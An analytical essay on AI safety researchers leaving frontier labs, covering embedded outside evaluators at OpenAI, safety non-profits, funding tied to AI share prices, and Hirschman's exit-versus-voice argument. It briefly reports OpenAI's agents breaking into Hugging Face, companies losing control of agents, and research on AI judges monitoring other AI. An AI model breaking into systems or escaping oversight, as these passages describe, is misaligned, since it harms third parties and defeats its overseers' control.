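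The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the most serious of these limits, because those are the models that worried Benton. A committee will learn what Transluce finds, which is better than nothing, but it may not be able to make managers fix the problems, as Altman's quick return in 2023 suggests.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly how the conditions limited Apollo's work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no such evidence, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer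 said.

Critics objected mainly that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx thought conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". After the dismissals in October, employees may also hesitate to speak frankly if their managers will know. Korbak, one of the three OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

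OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI also has a real security problem, since its code and unreleased models are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that people should be glad the programme exists, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should still say clearly that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

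That seems right. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Six weeks or four months also falls short of the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR and Transluce will still see far more than METR saw when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. They have this access because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI can decline to renew it.

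Assessors may also want to stay on good terms with the company because it might one day buy them. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The possibility of a later sale still leaves Goodfire in an awkward position as an assessor. OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

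### Forecasting and research at non-profits

Kokotajlo chose work that needs hardly any compute. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts how AI might develop. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a fictional company automates its own AI research. In one ending, the company races ahead of a Chinese competitor and loses control of its models. In the other, it slows down in time to keep control.

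A handful of people can write a forecast like this without training a model, but they lack current information. Kokotajlo's knowledge of how OpenAI worked in early 2024 gets less useful every month, and he can no longer see models before their release. The forecasters relied partly on METR's published time horizons, so they too depend indirectly on what the companies let METR test.

Some departing researchers want to develop safety methods, which requires models to experiment on. Rishub Jain and other former Google researchers founded Sampura Research, a London non-profit that became public in August 2026. They plan to build judges that combine people with AI. Companies increasingly use one AI system to check another's work, because people are too slow to read all that AI agents produce. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) calls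 Sampura "a kind of riposte" to this practice. Goodtech's *Laisser l'IA contrôler l'IA est une illusion selon des ex-Googlers* (2026) describes the founders as convinced that relying on AI alone to supervise AI is an illusion.

Bloomberg also notes the objection that AI may already be better than people at finding flaws in models. Adding a worse judge to a better one can still help if they make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI judge misses 10 of every 100 dangerous actions and a person misses 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person will catch 7 of the 10 that the AI missed, leaving 3. If the person's 30 misses include all 10 of the AI's, adding the person doesn't help. People have to be good at noticing something that AI judges overlook, and quick enough to keep up. Sampura is only a few months old, so it is too early to say whether it has found a way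 to do this.

This kind of research suits a non-profit fairly well. Sampura's founders can experiment on models that anyone can download, and if a method works on those, a frontier company can test it on its own models. The founders cannot easily find out whether it works on the strongest models, which are the ones they worry about. OpenAI's Superalignment team had access to those models but did not have enough chips.

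LawZero aims to do safety research on a much larger scale. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, founded it in Montreal in 2025. He had spent his career at universities, so LawZero is not a spin-out from an AI company, but he wants people from the companies to join it. In an open letter to researchers at frontier companies, Bengio (2026) asks those who truly put safety first to leave.

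LawZero aims to build AI that follows people's safety instructions and does not scheme against them. Most companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio instead proposes a system that only tries to understand the world and estimate how likely things are. Before an agent ran a program, for example, the system could estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was too high. Because the system would have no goals of its own, Bengio expects it to have no reason to deceive anyone. Critics of such proposals doubt that a system without goals can judge a very capable agent's plans, or that companies would accept the delays these checks would cause.

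In the letter, Bengio says that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and that LawZero plans to raise billions more. The commitment is large for a non-profit, about 27 times what AVERI had at its launch. But SSI has raised about 35 times as much as the two governments have committed, and SSI is small beside Anthropic. LawZero will need the billions it plans to raise if it wants to show that its method works on models as capable as the companies' own.

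Bengio concedes that leaving has a downside, since people inside the companies have access to "vastly more information and resources" than the public does, and he says he isn't judging those who stay. But he argues that their safety work has not slowed the race enough to justify taking part in it. Amodei, by contrast, argues for staying at the frontier.

### Philanthropy and the price of AI shares

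METR and the AI Futures Project, unlike SSI, have no shares to sell to investors. They depend on donations, and the money available for donations increasingly comes from AI companies.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving was also among AVERI's first donors, along with current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

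Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. He puts that at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Most of the money would go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic listed in November, so its early employees and investors can now sell or give away their shares more easily.

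Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5 per cent of their value each year, or $500 million. An evaluator with a $5 million grant finds that a new model is dangerous, the company shelves it, and the shares fall by a tenth. If the foundation then cuts every grant by a tenth, the evaluator loses $500,000. A small organisation would notice the loss, but it is hardly enough to make its researchers hide their finding that a model is dangerous.

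A general crash would be much worse. If AI shares lost half their value, the same foundation would have $250 million less to give each year, and every evaluator it supports might have to cut staff at once. Companies short of money would also be tempted to cut their own safety teams. A foundation can reduce this risk by selling its AI shares early and investing the money elsewhere.

The connection also has one advantage, because donors will have the most money when AI companies are growing fastest and evaluators have the most to do. A donor's influence may be a harder problem than the share price. Employees who donate shares often do so because they want someone to check on their employer, and the company cannot take those shares back. But a non-profit that depends on a few such donors may hesitate to criticise a company they admire, or to recommend a ban that would make their remaining shares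 worth much less.

Government money has different drawbacks. Canada and Germany can pay LawZero even if Anthropic's share price falls, but a new government can cancel what an earlier one promised. Both countries also want a strong AI industry of their own, and they may come to expect LawZero to help build one.

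## Whether leaving changes the laboratory left behind

Safety researchers who move to METR or LawZero no longer take part in the decisions of the company they left. If they were among the few people there arguing for caution, the company may become less careful without them. Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

### Hirschman on exit and voice

Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways did not improve even as they lost freight to trucks, including on long routes that should have suited trains. The Nigerian government covered the railways' losses, so managers could ignore the loss of revenue that economists generally expected to make a bad business improve. The customers who minded the bad service most, and would have complained loudest, had already switched to trucks. Shockley's laboratory was in a similar position after 1957, when Beckman kept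 funding it and Shockley kept working on his diode.

When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong, but they can also lose those most likely to make them fix it. Hirschman thought this could happen to state schools if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

Hirschman did not conclude that people should always stay. Managers listen to complaints partly because the complainers might leave. He criticised American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, knew in advance what they would say, and could discount it. Alex Turner made much the same criticism of colleagues who stayed at Google DeepMind.

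Hirschman also saw that some organisations are impossible to leave completely. Parents who pay for a private school still live among people who went to state schools. Similarly, someone who resigns from an AI company remains exposed to what it builds, and so has a reason to keep objecting from outside.

### Does the argument apply to safety researchers?

Hirschman's warning applies to an AI company only if the people who worry most about safety leave sooner than their colleagues. This happened at OpenAI in 2024, but it is much less clear that it has happened at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who is openly afraid of what AI may do, still leads a safety team there. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that not many people leave. Jacob Coxon was not a safety researcher, so his resignation did not directly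 weaken the safety teams.

For a departure to weaken opposition inside a lab, the leavers' objections must also have had some effect while they were there. OpenAI's managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for more compute. When that team broke up, the company lost good researchers but probably little effective opposition.

For departures to make a laboratory less concerned about safety, the people who replace those who left must care less about it. This is hard to check, because companies do not publish what their recruits believe. But in July 2026, two years after the departures, 350 OpenAI employees, including its head of safety, signed a petition about controlling the pace of AI development. So OpenAI still had people who were worried, although some of them may have become worried only that month, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

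Finally, leaving must silence the people who leave. OpenAI's old exit agreements came close to doing this by threatening departing employees' vested shares. Coxon, by contrast, reached far more people by resigning than he could have as an employee. However, former employees' knowledge of the company goes out of date, and they can no longer object to a decision before the company makes it.

Hirschman's argument therefore fits OpenAI in 2024 fairly well, except that the safety researchers had little influence to lose. So far, it fits Anthropic in 2026 poorly.

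### Yoshua Bengio's case for leaving

In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio asked researchers at frontier companies to consider whether they wanted to go on taking part. His argument has five premises:

1. The companies have begun to lose control of their AI agents, and no level of risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.
2. No company is prepared to build much more powerful AI safely, and neither is the United States or China, so it does not help for the more careful one to get there first.
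3. Governments are not on track to regulate AI in time, even though the companies ask them to.
4. Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model.
5. Researchers can do better work elsewhere, for example at LawZero, which needs more people.

He concludes that those who truly put safety first should leave. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources, and that chief executives face pressure from shareholders and competitors. He admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings so he could keep doing work he loved, and he clearly suspects that some of his readers are doing the same.

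Many people inside the companies already accept much of this. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan that is clearly on track, which supports Bengio's view that nobody is ready. Safety work has helped Anthropic's sales, which suggests that it can speed up a company's growth, but it can also stop a launch, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Even if all five premises are true, it does not quite follow that a safety researcher should resign. Safety work that is too weak to slow the race may still be better than whatever the company would do without it. The claim that no level of risk is acceptable does not settle the matter, because most of the risk would remain after the researcher left. Bengio, who founded LawZero and is recruiting for it, needs to show that the same person would reduce the risk more from outside, and LawZero is too new to provide much evidence.

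Bengio compares the AI race to the nuclear arms race. In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The comparison supports his call for a joint slowdown better than it supports individual resignations, which slow down one company at most.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a piece of career advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a harder line than Bengio. It says that, as a strong default, joining a frontier company is one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. It also says that people who plan to do only safety research there misunderstand the companies' priorities and incentives.

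### The case for staying

The usual reply is that somebody else will take the job. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) argues that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, so if a worried researcher turns down a safety post, it will go to someone equally able who does not care whether AI could destroy humanity. The company will move just as fast, and the new person may cover up faults in current models instead of looking for methods that might work on far more capable ones. Joe Benton heard a similar fear from colleagues at Anthropic.

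Halberstadt also thinks that resigning later has more effect than never joining, especially if several employees do it together. New recruits should therefore announce in advance what would make them leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers will drop a risky plan if they expect to lose at least 20 researchers over it, and 24 feel strongly enough to go. If all 24 threaten to leave together, the managers give in. If six have already resigned one at a time, and people with no such worries have replaced them, only 18 are left and the threat fails. But if those six resignations persuaded two other colleagues to join the remaining 18, the threat would work.

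Public resignations seem to encourage other people to speak up. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that support from colleagues who stayed set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. They may already have agreed with him, but his resignation gave them an occasion to say so.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes a more ambitious case for staying. He criticises the idea that worried people, companies and countries should all "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", whatever their competitors do. He would prefer a global pause (Plan A). If that fails, he wants the companies that take safety most seriously to be in the lead (Plan C). If two such companies were two months ahead of everyone else, they could agree to stop for nearly two months, use their most advanced models to study how to control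 the next ones, and release a safer system just before a careless competitor caught up. This needs good safety teams, which the companies will not have if everyone who is worried has resigned.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that people should prepare for the possibility that a global pause fails, but doubts that resignations damage those preparations. He thinks extreme versions of the strategy might, but tentatively expects reasonable ones to help a little, even with Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C works out the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI quickly to gain time to act before the bad side catches up. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace 2026), Alexander says that he has always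 put a mutual pause first, and accepts that the leading companies might fail to agree on one among themselves.

That risk seems to be the main weakness of Plan C. A company would have to give up its lead just when the lead was most valuable. Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's thinking moved in the other direction. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh argues that employees who believe their company is the most likely to do good can justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead.

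Zarkesh became more convinced of this during three months of talking to people outside Anthropic. Working there may have distorted Zarkesh's judgement, or spending time with critics may have. But Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to stop unilaterally, which fits Zarkesh's account. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November is evidence against it, though that wait is far shorter than the pause in Alexander's plan.

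Staying also gives some people work that they could not do anywhere else. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his move from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving to Anthropic, where he helps design the character of its model, Claude. He can help write what outside critics can comment on after publication. Carlsmith spoke for neither organisation in the essay, but he showed it to the communications staff of both before publishing it. That may have been only a courtesy, but people who stay have to consider their employer when they speak in public.

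### The petition and OpenAI's changes of position

The largest public act of voice so far is the "pacing the frontier" petition of July 2026, which had 1,224 signatures within about a day. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and a count of signatories by employer. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are approximate because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Senior staff signed at higher rates than these averages.

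The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the companies' dealings with regulators might explain it. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of a model. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the petition understated the danger.

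The cautious wording helped attract senior signatories, but it makes the petition weak evidence that staff can change a company's position. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Amodei signed it. Employees who ask the government for something their chief executive also wants put little pressure on him. The petition did show worried staff how many colleagues agreed with them, which would make it easier to organise something more demanding.

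Curi found better evidence of pressure in OpenAI's political decisions. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised the group. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

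An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policies followed from what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that was advancing. Other sources said that executives were also adapting to public hostility. Once they expected regulation regardless, it made sense to support rules they could live with. Employees who campaigned for a change have a reason to claim credit for it, while managers have a reason to deny that staff pressure moved them. The cancelled donation is the most convincing example of staff influence because researchers had criticised that particular group, but the public evidence does not show why Brockman changed his mind.

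### Who has influence over managers

Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. Very few people can improve the best models, and competitors bid heavily for them. One OpenAI investor said that chief executives could keep such people only by putting safety first and accepting regulation. Managers listen to these researchers because they could easily leave, which is Hirschman's point about voice.

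Most safety staff do not have this power. A company that loses its best pretraining researchers may find that its next model is worse than its competitors', but it can probably launch the same model on the same day if a safety researcher leaves. When OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff in October, it evidently thought it could manage without them.

Safety researchers can still have influence if colleagues with scarcer skills agree with them. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Anthropic's chief science officer, who are all responsible for making models more capable, were among those who signed the petition. A few safety researchers, such as Jan Leike, are also well known enough for their departure to embarrass a company. But employees can also use their influence for purposes other than safety, as OpenAI's staff did when they brought Altman back in November 2023.

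AI researchers may not stay scarce, either. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with two writers on labour in the technology industry, describes how ordinary tech workers have recently lost much of their power over employers, especially because of AI. Leading AI researchers have so far been an exception. But if OpenAI and Anthropic automate AI research, they will need fewer of these people, and managers could find them easiest to ignore when the risk is greatest.

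### What companies changed after public resignations

Four days after Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. He also backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and at the end of the month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with drawing attention to AI safety.

The resignation may have led to the changes, but the timing is also consistent with other explanations. The attack on Hugging Face had already embarrassed OpenAI and given it a practical reason to invite evaluators in. More than a thousand employees had signed the petition, the government was restricting new models, and the public was turning against the companies. These pressures may have caused both the resignation and the changes. GPT-6.1 Astra's test results would have been a good reason to shelve it even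 if nobody had resigned.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in September 2026 without Coxon's resignation. They could look for internal messages in which managers discussed it before making a decision, or compare his company with others that had similar accidents but no famous resignation. That comparison would be weak because there are only a handful of frontier companies and they all watch one another. Resignations may also work slowly, by persuading voters or discouraging recruits, and those effects would be even harder to trace to one person.

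The clearest case is from 2024, when OpenAI stopped threatening to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman apologised for the threat only after Vox reported it, so journalists were at least as important as Daniel Kokotajlo and the others who had left. The change made it safer for former employees to speak but did not give the safety researchers still at OpenAI more compute.
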